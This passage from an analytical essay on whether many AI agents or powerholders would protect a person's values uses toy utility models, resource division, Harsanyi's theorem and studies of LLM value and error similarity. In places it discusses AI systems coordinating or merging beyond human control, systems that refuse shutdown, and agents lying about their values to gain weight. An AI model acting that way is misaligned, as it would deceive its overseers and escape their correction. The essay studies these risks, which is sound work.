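More capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them on largely the same text. Part of the trend may be a measurement effect, because weaker models answered less consistently and inconsistent answers make any two models look less alike.

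Two models' values can also be very similar on average and still differ ruinously. Suppose two models assign the same utilities to 499 of 500 outcomes, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first assigns the last outcome a utility of 0, and the second assigns it 5. Their cosine similarity is still about 0.98, but the second model would almost certainly rank that outcome above all the others.

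In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions in which each answer expressed a different value, such as security, tradition or benevolence. They gave these to five American and five Chinese models, and the value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

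The contrast probably exaggerates how much people differ from one another. Each profile consists of only ten averages, and the human profiles are much noisier because each person answered about 110 questions while the models answered thousands. When Huang and colleagues averaged the human profiles, the result correlated at 0.99 with the average of the models' profiles.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts human value profiles into several types and finds that most leading models are closest to the same type, which fits only 10.5% of respondents to the World Values Survey. This may be compatible with the Reddit study, in which the models ranked values much as people do on average and differed mainly in how high their scores were.

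Studies of factual mistakes have an advantage over studies of values because they can measure every model against a right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hints of the same pattern between GPT-4.1 and the Claude models, but its sample had only 46 questions, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

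Models also tend to write alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that answers from different models had an average similarity in meaning of 71% to 82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold they took from the earlier study.

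Some similarity remained, since the pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often. In a new sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Either way, models that use the same metaphor may still have different goals for the future.

### What stated preferences can show

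Forced choices can show which of the offered outcomes a model currently tends to favour, but they are a weaker guide to whether it has settled values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, changing only the feature that made it worth choosing, and kept the 100 sets that passed their checks. They then compared each original and its six variants with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with consistent preferences should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one.

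Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences kept the right order throughout, although the models nearly always preferred the stronger version in direct comparisons of two versions. Consistency did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models kept the order 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. With reasoning, these figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

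The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, and most sequences did rise overall. It is also lenient toward a model that ignores the changes, which keeps the order perfectly. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about inferring a utility function from survey answers. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, subjects on which people's values also differ.

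Answers to different kinds of question may not match either. Huang and colleagues also gave their models a standard values questionnaire, and the results correlated at only 0.32 with the values the models favoured when giving advice. The correlation for people was also low, at 0.41.

None of these studies shows what a model would endorse after long reflection. Reasoning for a little longer already changes the answers, and nobody knows how much longer reasoning would change them. Models that agree today could move apart as they acquire different memories and tasks. Their agreement may also reflect similar training in how to answer politely, much as people's public agreement can reflect social pressure. And a survey can cover only outcomes that somebody has thought of, while extreme optimisation would produce others.

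### Independent and common deviations

Similarity between agents is good for A only if they are also similar to her. Write U for A's utility function and U_i for agent i's. For any future f, we can divide the difference between them into two parts:

U_i(f) = U(f) + c(f) + d_i(f).

Here c is the *common deviation*, the part of the difference that all the agents share, and d_i is the *independent deviation*, the part specific to agent i. Differences that arise by chance during training or reflection would mostly be independent. Overlapping training data, or a blind spot shared by a whole culture, would produce a common deviation.

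Comparing the agents with one another can't reveal c, because agents that all depart from A's values in the same way agree with one another as much as agents that all share A's values. On factual questions, a shared error can be detected by checking the answers against the correct one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The majority might do worse than the best model simply because it includes weaker ones, but if the models' errors were independent, they would not coincide so often.

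Humans may have common deviations too. Forethought points out that much moral progress came about because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds never to complain. Even if A cares about such beings, most other agents might neglect them in the same way and for the same reasons. If the agents combined their values, independent deviations might largely cancel out, but the common one would remain.

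## Resources divided among separate optimisers

Suppose that agents 1 to n don't fight, bargain or merge, and each fills its own part of the universe with whatever it likes best. Carlsmith offers this as one way to get from a single optimiser to many. Someone who already accepts that a slightly different B would be no better for A than a paperclip maximiser can imagine one region of paperclips, one of staples and one of thumbtacks. If all three are worthless to A, the mixture is no better for her than a universe of paperclips.

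### The arithmetic of shares

Write s_i for agent i's share of all resources, and v_i for the score A would give to a future in which agent i had everything. If A's values are linear and each agent optimises only its own portion, A's score is

s_1v_1 + s_2v_2 + … + s_nv_n.

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest v_i. Adding an agent raises the average only if the new agent's values suit A better than those of the agents whose resources it takes.

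In the earlier example, A valued X at 10 per unit and W at 0.01, and a single B who valued W at 11 ruined the future for her. Suppose instead that every agent has its own version of W, worth 11 per unit to that agent and 0.01 to A. Each agent fills its portion with its own W, so every v_i is 0.1%. A's score is then 0.1% whether there are two agents or a million.

A's score is higher if some agents differ from her more mildly. Suppose nine of ten equal owners build their own Ws, and the tenth builds Y, which is worth 9 per unit to A. Her score is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 9.1%.

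A would have the same expected score if one of the ten, picked at random, ruled alone. She would then have a 10% chance of a future that scores 90% and a 90% chance of one that scores 0.1%. In general, if A's values are linear, a division of resources is worth as much to her as a lottery in which each agent's chance of winning everything equals its share. So if she should expect little from a sole ruler picked by that lottery, she should expect just as little from the division, although its outcome is more predictable.

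### When the sum is misleading

The formula assumes that A can value each portion separately and add up the results. That may be wrong if her values are about the universe as a whole. Suppose there are five equal owners, and A's value is the product of five factors, each between 0 and 1. Each owner leaves a different factor at 0 and brings the other four to 1, so any of them as sole ruler would give A a score of zero. If A multiplies the factors within each portion, every portion is worth nothing, and so is the total. If she first averages each factor over the whole universe, every average is 0.8 and her score is 0.8^5, or about 33% of the maximum.

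Which method makes sense depends on the factors. Happiness on one planet doesn't seem to make up for its absence on another, so A should probably multiply happiness and freedom within each life or society. Scientific knowledge and natural beauty might complement each other even when they are far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that if variety matters morally, a future of almost identical lives might lose nearly all its value. Many separate owners would tend to produce more variety than one ruler, but this helps A only if their portions contain something she values.

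The formula also treats each v_i as fixed, although an agent with a small share of the resources might use it differently from an agent with everything. Carlsmith considers the related possibility that rivals would keep each agent below, say, 90% of the utility it could otherwise reach, and that only the search for the rest leads to the strange outcomes A dislikes. He says he has trouble finding a compelling example, and notes that an agent always does the best it can with the options it has.

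In some constructed examples, dividing the resources raises A's score. Suppose that making any version of W first requires a factory that uses up 5% of all the resources in the universe. A sole ruler would build one, because 95% of the resources at 11 per unit is worth more to it than 100% at 10. But an owner with a share s gains from a factory only if 11(s − 0.05) is more than 10s, so s must be above 55%. If two agents divide the universe equally, neither will build a factory, both will make X, and A's score will rise from about 0.1% to 100%.

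A second example comes from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor. They imagine people who want three things: basic goods such as food and shelter, computer simulations of themselves, and flourishing new civilisations. Everyone values the civilisations a little, wherever they are, but nobody values anyone else's basic goods or simulations. If x, y and g are the amounts spent on a person's basic goods, on her simulations and on the new civilisations, her utility is

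√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g.

An extra dollar of basic goods adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. Each person therefore spends her first $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations. A sole ruler with $100 trillion would spend $400 on basic goods and almost everything else on copies of herself. If ten billion people instead owned $10,000 each and made no deals, they would together spend $4 trillion on basic goods and $96 trillion on simulations.

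The new civilisations get nothing in either case. So even owners who all share some of A's values may build nothing she cares about, because each has a use it likes better. However, division raises the share that goes to basic goods from almost nothing to 4%. With 250 billion owners it would reach 100%, since each would have only $400. If A cares whether other people have food and shelter, this gives her a reason, independent of deals, to prefer division.

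Both examples depend on the owners' portions being small relative to their needs. This may be common today, but it would be unusual after space is settled. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If eight billion people divided them equally, each would have two and a half galaxies, which is far more than anyone needs for food and shelter. The plant in the first example would have to require the resources of a billion galaxies to make the difference it does. A research project might also need a lot of resources, but once one owner has finished it, the others may be able to copy the results.

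### What a small share is worth

In the some-share version of the claim, suppose 1% of all resources goes toward A's exact values and the other agents use the remaining 99% to make their Ws. With linear values, A's score is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. This is eleven times her score without a share, but still very low, and nearly all of it comes from her own 1%.

Suppose A's values are satiable, and a thousandth of all resources, well used, would give her a score of 99%. A 1% share is ten times that amount, so her score is at least 99% even if everyone else's portion is worthless to her.

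A could instead have a 1% chance that somebody with her exact values becomes sole ruler. The table compares this chance with a guaranteed 1% share of resources, assuming that whatever the other agents build is worth nothing to her. The middle row is for values that grow with the square root of resources, so four times the resources are worth twice as much.

| A's values | Score from a certain 1% share | Expected score from a 1% chance of everything |
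|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 1% |
| Square root of resources | 10% | 1% |
| Satiable (99% from a thousandth) | At least 99% | 1% |

If A's values are linear, she is indifferent between the two, and the faster her returns diminish, the more strongly she should prefer the share. This seems to explain much of the intuition that a world with many powers is safer than a world with one. If a person's values are satiable and she imagines that she, or people like her, will have a secure place in a multipolar future, she is right to find that future reassuring. This reason for reassurance does not apply to a multipolar future in which she has no share.

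The share also has to be large enough. In this example, a millionth of the resources would be only a thousandth of what A needs, but far more than enough for someone who wanted only a happy civilisation in one solar system.

### Which values a share would satisfy

It therefore matters whether many people's values on reflection are satiable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. They find it troubling that linear views also favour extreme gambles. Someone with linear values should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed wonderful civilisation that never leaves the solar system.

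The same test applies to shares of power. Someone whose values are linear should exchange a secure 1% share for a 2% chance that a dictator with her exact values takes everything, since this roughly doubles her expected score. Many people would refuse. Some of them may be objecting to dictatorship as such, but a refusal is also some evidence that their values aren't linear.

A view that limits the total value of a very large universe is almost linear over the part that our civilisation can affect, as the section on a single optimiser described. On such a view, A should be almost indifferent between the share and the gamble in the table. To be content with a small share, she needs a view that sets a fairly low limit on the value our civilisation can add. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view sometimes ranks one option above another that is more likely to reach some levels of total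 goodness and at least as likely to reach all the others. This is a reason to doubt that the view is right, but some people might still hold it on reflection.

A faces a further difficulty if she limits goods and bads separately. Her own portion can provide all the goods she wants, but owning it doesn't let her prevent others from creating things she abhors. Suppose one star system's worth of suffering anywhere is enough to halve the value of the future, and each owner, whatever the size of its portion, has an independent 99.9% chance of avoiding that much suffering. A sole owner would probably avoid it, but the chance that 10,000 owners all do is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. A would be worse off with many owners even if she were one of them. The danger is greater if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill find intuitively plausible, the worst feasible world is much worse than the best is good.

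A may also be unsure whether her values on reflection would be linear or satiable. She doesn't need to know this to choose between a 1% share and a 1% chance of everything, because the share is at least as good either way and better if her values are satiable. If the alternative is a 2% chance of everything, the better option may depend on which she has. By taking the gamble, she gains one percentage point if her values are linear and loses at least 97 if they are satiable. If she thinks both equally likely, the gamble is worth taking only if a point on the linear scale matters at least 97 times as much as a point on the satiable scale.

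Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against scoring the best feasible future at 100% on every view and then averaging the scores. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Averaging in this way implies that the discovery should have made people give linear views less than a billionth of their former weight in decisions about ordinary, small-scale benefits, which seems absurd. The comparison methods they find most plausible treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as larger on linear views than on bounded ones. If they are right, a linear view might well dominate A's decisions even when she thinks she probably doesn't hold it.

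### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the question of how many people should hold power after a rapid advance in AI. It considers only the chance of reaching a near-best future and assumes the correct moral view is linear. The main model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* hold the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. *Rivals* also have linear values, but theirs are not resource-compatible with the bodhisattvas', so the same resources can't give both groups most of what they want. A rival might wish to keep space untouched or fill it with copies of himself. *Easygoers*, by far the most common, get diminishing returns from extra resources and care little about distant galaxies.

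An auction then allocates the resources of space. The easygoers bid up prices in and around the Milky Way, but everything further away stays cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide it between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the future has B/(R + B) of its possible value.

Suppose that each of N powerholders is independently a bodhisattva with probability p or a rival with probability q. The chance that there is at least one person of either kind is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. Whenever there is, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). The expected value of the future is therefore

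(p/(p + q)) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N).

The table gives the results if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

A small group of powerholders probably includes no bodhisattva, so each additional person is another chance to include one. Once the group almost certainly includes at least one bodhisattva or rival, adding more people makes the result less variable but leaves the average at 50%.

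If everyone received an equal share of the resources and kept it, the bodhisattvas would hold 0.01% on average, however many powerholders there were. But in the model, a lone bodhisattva and a lone rival among 10,000 people each start with 0.01% and end up with about half of nearly everything, because the others don't want it. A small share can therefore be worth a lot even under linear values, if most other owners are satiable and willing to sell.

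Forethought acknowledges that this may not last. Most people today care little about distant galaxies, but they might want more after reflection, after satisfying their other wishes, or if new technology lets them personally enjoy huge quantities of resources. If a tenth of powerholders were rivals and one in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, the limit would be only 0.1%, and a hundred powerholders would be enough to reach it.

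Forethought's rough estimate is that between one in a million and one in four people are bodhisattvas. It multiplies three probabilities: that a person is strongly committed to doing the most good (0.1% to 50%), that they then reflect in the right way (10% to 50%), and that they started from the right intuitions (1% to 100%). If rivals are roughly as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds a similar amount of value until there are between 100,000 and a million, after which the gains soon level off.

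The model doesn't test whether value is fragile, because it assumes the no-share version of the claim: a future without a bodhisattva is worth nothing. A rival's ideal future could be worth 40% as much to a bodhisattva as its own, even if the two aren't resource-compatible. In that case, the limit in the table would be 70% instead of 50%.

The model also assumes that all bodhisattvas have the same values. If value is very fragile, they may not agree on what flourishing is, and anyone with a different notion of it may count as a rival. Suppose that the one person in 10,000 who seems to be a bodhisattva could belong to any of a hundred equally common factions, only one of which has A's exact values. From A's point of view, p falls to one in a million and q rises to 199 in a million. The limit falls from 50% to 0.5%, and adding more powerholders cannot raise it. The model's encouraging results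 therefore depend on values close to A's being good enough for A.

The other models in *The value of moral diversity* cover other effects of the number of powerholders. Having more powerholders makes it easier to fund things that everyone values slightly, with gains up to about a million people. Powerful people may also reflect better if some of their equals disagree with them, though most of this benefit comes from the first ten to a hundred people. Someone with rare values might discover an important idea that the others would accept on reflection, which could justify up to 10,000 powerholders. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone willing and able to destroy a great deal of value. When Forethought adds such people to the main model, the benefits stop at around 10,000 powerholders.

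Overall, the best number of powerholders in the models is between 10^4 and 10^6. Forethought thinks the true number is probably higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. In the table, going from ten million powerholders to a million barely changes the expected value, while going from a thousand to ten removes nearly all of it. A takeover by a small group would therefore be much worse than a gradual rise in inequality.

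Forethought admits that its figures are very sensitive to guesses about things that are hard to estimate. It also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living humans do. This is least realistic for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to be colleagues with similar backgrounds. If a thousand powerholders consisted of ten groups, and everyone within a group thought alike, there would be only ten independent chances of a bodhisattva, and the expected value would be 0.1% instead of 9%.

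### Whether the owners would stay apart

This arithmetic assumes that resources stay divided, but power might become concentrated. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that any concentration of power through AI would probably reinforce itself, because those in charge could use their AI systems to secure their position. Growth could also concentrate resources without any deliberate effort. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an argument that an actor with more than half of the world's resources could gain a growing share of output even if it refused to trade.

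The argument depends on economies growing faster as they get bigger. Suppose that one actor has 60 units and everyone else together has 40, and that in each period an economy of size x grows by x%. After one period they have 96 and 56, and after three periods the first actor's share has risen from 60% to 77%. If both grew at the same constant rate, their shares would never change. The commenter guessed that Earth has enough room for growth that this process could give one actor decisive power before anyone settled space.

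In that case the future would not be multipolar and the claim would not apply. But if several actors reach space, their shares might last a very long time, because in the first period of settlement they may claim almost everything that will ever be within reach. The rules for claiming resources would therefore matter a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a first-come rule would favour whoever is most willing and able to grab. Such a rule would tend to give the largest portions to agents with linear values and the smallest to those who are easily satisfied. An equal division with little trade would have the opposite fault, giving many resources to people with no use for them.

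Agents whose resources are secure might still try to influence each other, because a utility function can cover the whole universe, including regions the agent doesn't own. An agent that wants all of space to remain untouched loses something whenever a neighbour settles a planet, and one that hates suffering will care about it in a neighbour's territory as well as its own. Each would have a reason to bargain with its neighbours or threaten them.

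Complete separation also fits poorly with extreme optimisation. The owners in the example with ten billion people spend everything on themselves, although all of them would be better off by their own standards if they all contributed to the civilisations that they each value a little. Forethought warns that a world of millions of independent states might miss such gains, because each state would prefer the others to contribute. Separation could therefore last if agreements were hard to make or enforce. But agents who can search a vast range of futures for the best one would probably also look for better arrangements with their neighbours.

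## Many agents acting as one merged agent

Agents who look for better arrangements with their neighbours might end up merging into one. The argument that this would be no better for A rests on what Carlsmith calls *multipolar-unipolar equivalence*. This is the assumption that, as far as value fragility is concerned, joint optimisation of the future by agents 1 to n is equivalent to intense optimisation by a single agent whose values also differ at least slightly from A's.

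In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people try to play them off against each other. He expects such agents to coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. Even if he is right, A might like what the merged agent does a great deal or very little.

### Why agents might merge

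Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the aims of the new company. AI systems might avoid both sets of problems by building a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and then handing everything they own over to it. They would need to check the new system only once, while they were building it. Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

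Agents that can't merge in this way might still be able to modify themselves to all maximise the same combined function. Dai noted that they might need a trusted third party to verify the change, so the process could stop when only two blocs remained. According to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a system that lets humans shut it down or alter it could not easily merge with one that doesn't. If the systems under human control have the values closest to A's, a merger might leave out the agents she would most like it to include.

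The more formal case for merging is about efficiency. An arrangement is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Suppose a joint decision-maker gives up 3 units of agent 2's utility in one choice to gain 1 unit for agent 1, and in another choice gives up 3 units of agent 1's utility to gain 1 for agent 2. Both agents would be 2 units better off if it reversed both choices. A decision-maker avoids this kind of waste if it trades one agent's utility for the other's at the same rate in every choice, which amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the two.

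### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave this idea its best-known form. His subject was how a society should weigh the interests of its members, but the same mathematics applies to a merged agent. It has three assumptions:

1. Each agent ranks lotteries over outcomes by their expected utility.
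2. The merged agent does so too, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
3. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, the merged agent is also indifferent between them.

It follows that the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the others, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

U_M(f) = w_1U_1(f) + w_2U_2(f) + … + w_nU_n(f).

The third assumption alone would allow negative weights. We can rule them out by also assuming that the merged agent prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one agent does and no agent has the opposite preference.

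Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain geometrically why every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities. With two agents, each possible policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are their expected utilities. Because the agents can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. Any Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

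The theorem describes what a rational and efficient merged agent would be like, but doesn't predict that anyone will form one. It also doesn't apply to agents whose values can't be represented by a utility function.

### A joint decision about X and W

In a two-agent version of the invented example where every agent has its own W, the agents have equal power. Agent 1 values W1 at 11 and W2 at 0.01, and agent 2 does the reverse. Both agents and A value X at 10. A has no power and values W1 and W2 at 0.01 each.

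If the two agents merge with equal weights, X is worth 20 per unit to them jointly and each W is worth 11.01, so they put all their resources into X. Each agent gets 10 per unit, compared with 5.505 if they had split the resources equally and made their own Ws. A's score is 100%, compared with 0.1% if they had divided the resources or if either had ruled alone.

Multipolar-unipolar equivalence is true in this example, since the two agents act as a single optimiser whose values differ from A's. On average they value each W at 5.505, far more than she does. The single-agent claim is also true of each agent separately. But multipolar value fragility is false, because A gets everything she could have hoped for.

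The argument from equivalence treats the merged agent as one more agent with slightly wrong values. But the merged agent's values combine those of the agents who formed it, so a use of resources that only one of them wants counts for less than a use they all want. Even if each agent's values are fragile relative to A's, the combination may not be. Defending the multipolar claim with this argument requires showing that maximizing the merged utility function would produce a future A would dislike.

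With more agents, the example becomes more favourable to A. If n equal agents each value their own W at v, X is worth 10n to them jointly and each W is worth v + 0.01(n − 1). The merged agent therefore chooses X as long as v is less than about 10n, which is about 20 for two agents and about ten million for a million agents.

### How weights and scales change the result

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that they may be chosen arbitrarily. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that even a policy of serving agent 1 and ignoring agent 2 is Pareto-optimal, though agent 2 would be unlikely to agree to it.

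If agent 1 has weight w and agent 2 has weight 1 − w, the merged agent values X at 10 and W1 at 11w + 0.01(1 − w). It chooses W1 if w is more than about 91%, which gives A a score of 0.1%. A merger between a very powerful agent and a weak one may therefore be no better for A than rule by the powerful one.

The scales matter as much as the weights. Utility functions have no natural units, so we can multiply all of an agent's utilities by 20 without changing its choices. But in a weighted sum, this has the same effect as multiplying the agent's weight by 20. If we do this to agent 1 in the example, W1 beats X by 220.01 to 210. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes more generally that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function has a meaning of its own.

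There are several proposals for setting the scale of each agent's utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) measures everyone's utility in a common unit, although its method sometimes leads to a product of utilities rather than a sum. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds assumptions that yield equal weights over a given menu of options. A simpler and common method assigns 0 to each agent's worst option and 1 to its best.

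With this last method, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. If the only options are X, W1 and W2, the merged agent picks X. Adding an option Z, worth −1,000 to agent 1 and 0.01 to agent 2, changes agent 1's scale. X, W1 and W2 now all lie between 0.989 and 1 on that scale, so agent 1 looks almost indifferent among them. The merged agent then picks W2, and A's score falls from 100% to 0.1%.

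Agent 1 would presumably reject this deal, because it can get 5.505 without one. Real agents would probably settle the weights by bargaining, and would compare each offer with their *fallback*, meaning what they can expect without an agreement. The fallbacks can help A even when power is very unequal. Suppose agent 1 owns 95% of the resources and agent 2 owns 5%. Without a deal, each makes its own W, which gives agent 1 about 10.45 and agent 2 about 0.56. Agent 1 won't accept a future of pure X, which is worth only 10 to it, but both agents gain if X gets between about 5.5% and 55% of the resources and W1 gets the rest.

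A's score after such a deal would be between 6% and 55%, compared with 0.1% without one. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over their fallbacks, which here would give X about 30%. The weights don't determine which mixture the agents would choose, because all these mixtures maximise the same weighted sum, which gives agent 1 about 91% of the weight. Critch lists this as a limitation of his results.

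Agents may also gain by lying about their values. If agent 1 claimed to value W1 at 21, a merged agent that believed it would choose W1 over X by 21.01 to 20. If agent 2 told the same lie about W2, the two Ws would tie. The agents might then split the resources and get 5.505 each, about half of what they would have got by being honest. Dai's procedure doesn't prevent this, because it checks only that the new system maximises the agreed function, not whether the function reflects what the original agents wanted.

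### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also requires the agents to agree about probabilities. Critch worked out what happens when they don't. In the example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

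If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. They are in effect betting on the colour, although neither cares about it. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after looking at the cake can't carry out the bet, because the colour makes no difference to the sum.

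Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must use each agent's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that agent. It must also multiply each agent's weight by the probability that agent gave to what the merged agent has since observed, given the merged agent's actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. When the agents share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula. Dai had proposed averaging the agents' probabilities as well as their utilities, but a robot built that way with equal weights would have cut the cake in half.

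Bets of this kind can be very bad for A. In the example of two equal agents with their own Ws, agent 1 might be 95% sure a certain event will happen while agent 2 is 95% sure it won't. They could agree to make W1 if it happens and W2 if it doesn't. Each expects 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 10.45, which is more than the 10 it would get from X. So they take the bet, and A's score is 0.1% whoever wins.

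Many small disagreements can have a similar effect. If agent 1 assigns 60% probability to each of 13 events, agent 2 assigns 50% to each, and all of them happen, agent 1's weight rises from 50% to more than 91%. The merged agent will then switch from X to W1 if it still has resources to use.

The danger may be smaller than these examples suggest. Critch assumes that the agents know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but very capable agents who can share their evidence may rarely disagree so strongly about anything they can later check.

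The agents can act as one even if their beliefs differ. Their best policy is also the best policy for a single agent that is unsure which of them is right about the world and assumes that whoever is right also has the correct utility function. Both this equivalence and multipolar value fragility hold in the bet between agents 1 and 2.

### When merging leaves A no better off

Even when the agents have equal weights and shared beliefs, A's score depends on how their values overlap. The table gives five versions of the invented example, and in each one A still values X at 10 and any W at 0.01.

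| What the two agents value | What they make together | A's score if they divide the resources | A's score if they merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at 10, and each its own W at 11 | X | 0.1% | 100% |
| X at 10, and both the same W at 11 | W | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| X at 10, and each its own W at 25 | Either W | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nothing except its own W | Either W | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| X at 9, V at 10, and each its own Y at 11 | V | 90% | 0.1% |

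When both agents overvalue the same W, merging does not correct them. When each values its own W at 25, they have little reason to merge, because each gets more from making its own W with half the resources than from a universe of X. The agents who value only their own Ws are like a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser. No use of resources appeals to both, so a merger gains them nothing over an equal split, and A gets nothing from it either.

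In the last version, merging makes things much worse for A, which shows that the best outcome for the agents together may not be good for someone outside the group. A values each agent's Y at 9 and V at only 0.01, while neither agent gets anything from the other's Y. If the agents stay apart, each makes its own Y and A does well. If they merge, they make V, because its combined value to them is 20, compared with 18 for X and 11 for either Y. Neither agent would have made V alone, so nobody watching them separately would have seen that their shared enthusiasm for it was a problem.

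So A does well only if the agents all highly value something that she also values highly. Each agent must also have its own favourite that it prefers to this shared one. No single agent can have enough weight, or care enough about its favourite, to outvote the rest. And there must be no other compromise that the agents like better and she doesn't.

### Averaging out independent deviations

The same conditions can be put in terms of the common deviation c and the independent deviations d_i from A's utility function U. If the weights add up to 1 and all the functions use the same scale, the merged function is

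U_M(f) = U(f) + c(f) + w_1d_1(f) + … + w_nd_n(f).

Suppose the independent deviations for any given future have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. With n equally weighted agents, the standard deviation of their weighted average is σ/√n, so with a hundred agents it is a tenth of σ. Unequal weights reduce it less. If one agent has half the weight and 99 others share the rest equally, it falls only to about half of σ. Copies of one system again count as a single agent.

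Extreme optimisation partly undoes this gain, because the merged agent tends to pick futures that it overrates. If there were 10^100 possible futures, and the deviations were normally distributed and independent across futures, the largest deviation would be about 21σ for a single agent and about 2σ for a hundred agents merged with equal weights. Averaging still helps a great deal in this case, but less if a few agents have enormous deviations. If one of a hundred agents valued its own W at 2,000, the merged agent would value that W at about 20 and choose it over X.

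The bound for a single optimiser also applies here, so the merger costs A at most twice the largest difference between U_M and U. With ten agents who each have their own W, the merged function differs from hers by at most 1.1 per unit, which guarantees her a score of at least 78%. With a hundred agents, the guarantee rises to about 98%. (With two, the bound guarantees nothing, although A's actual score in the example is 100%.)

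Adding agents does not reduce c. If this common deviation has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, a hundred equal agents reduce the total to about 0.14σ, and a million reduce it only to 0.10σ. The shared errors of today's language models suggest that c could be large for AI systems. It could also be large if A's values are unusual, because c includes the difference between her values and the average agent's. Someone with near-average values can therefore expect a better outcome from a merger than someone with rare moral convictions.

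A might offset a common deviation if she had some power. Suppose all the other agents value X at 10 and W at 11. If A joined the merger with more than about 9% of the weight, the merged agent would choose X and her score would rise from 0.1% to 100%. But owning a tenth of the resources wouldn't get her that much weight. If the others used their nine-tenths for W and she used her tenth for X, they would get 10.9 per unit. A universe of X would give them only 10, so they would refuse her terms. Her score would then be about 10%, the same as if each agent used its own resources separately.

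## Trade between agents with similar values

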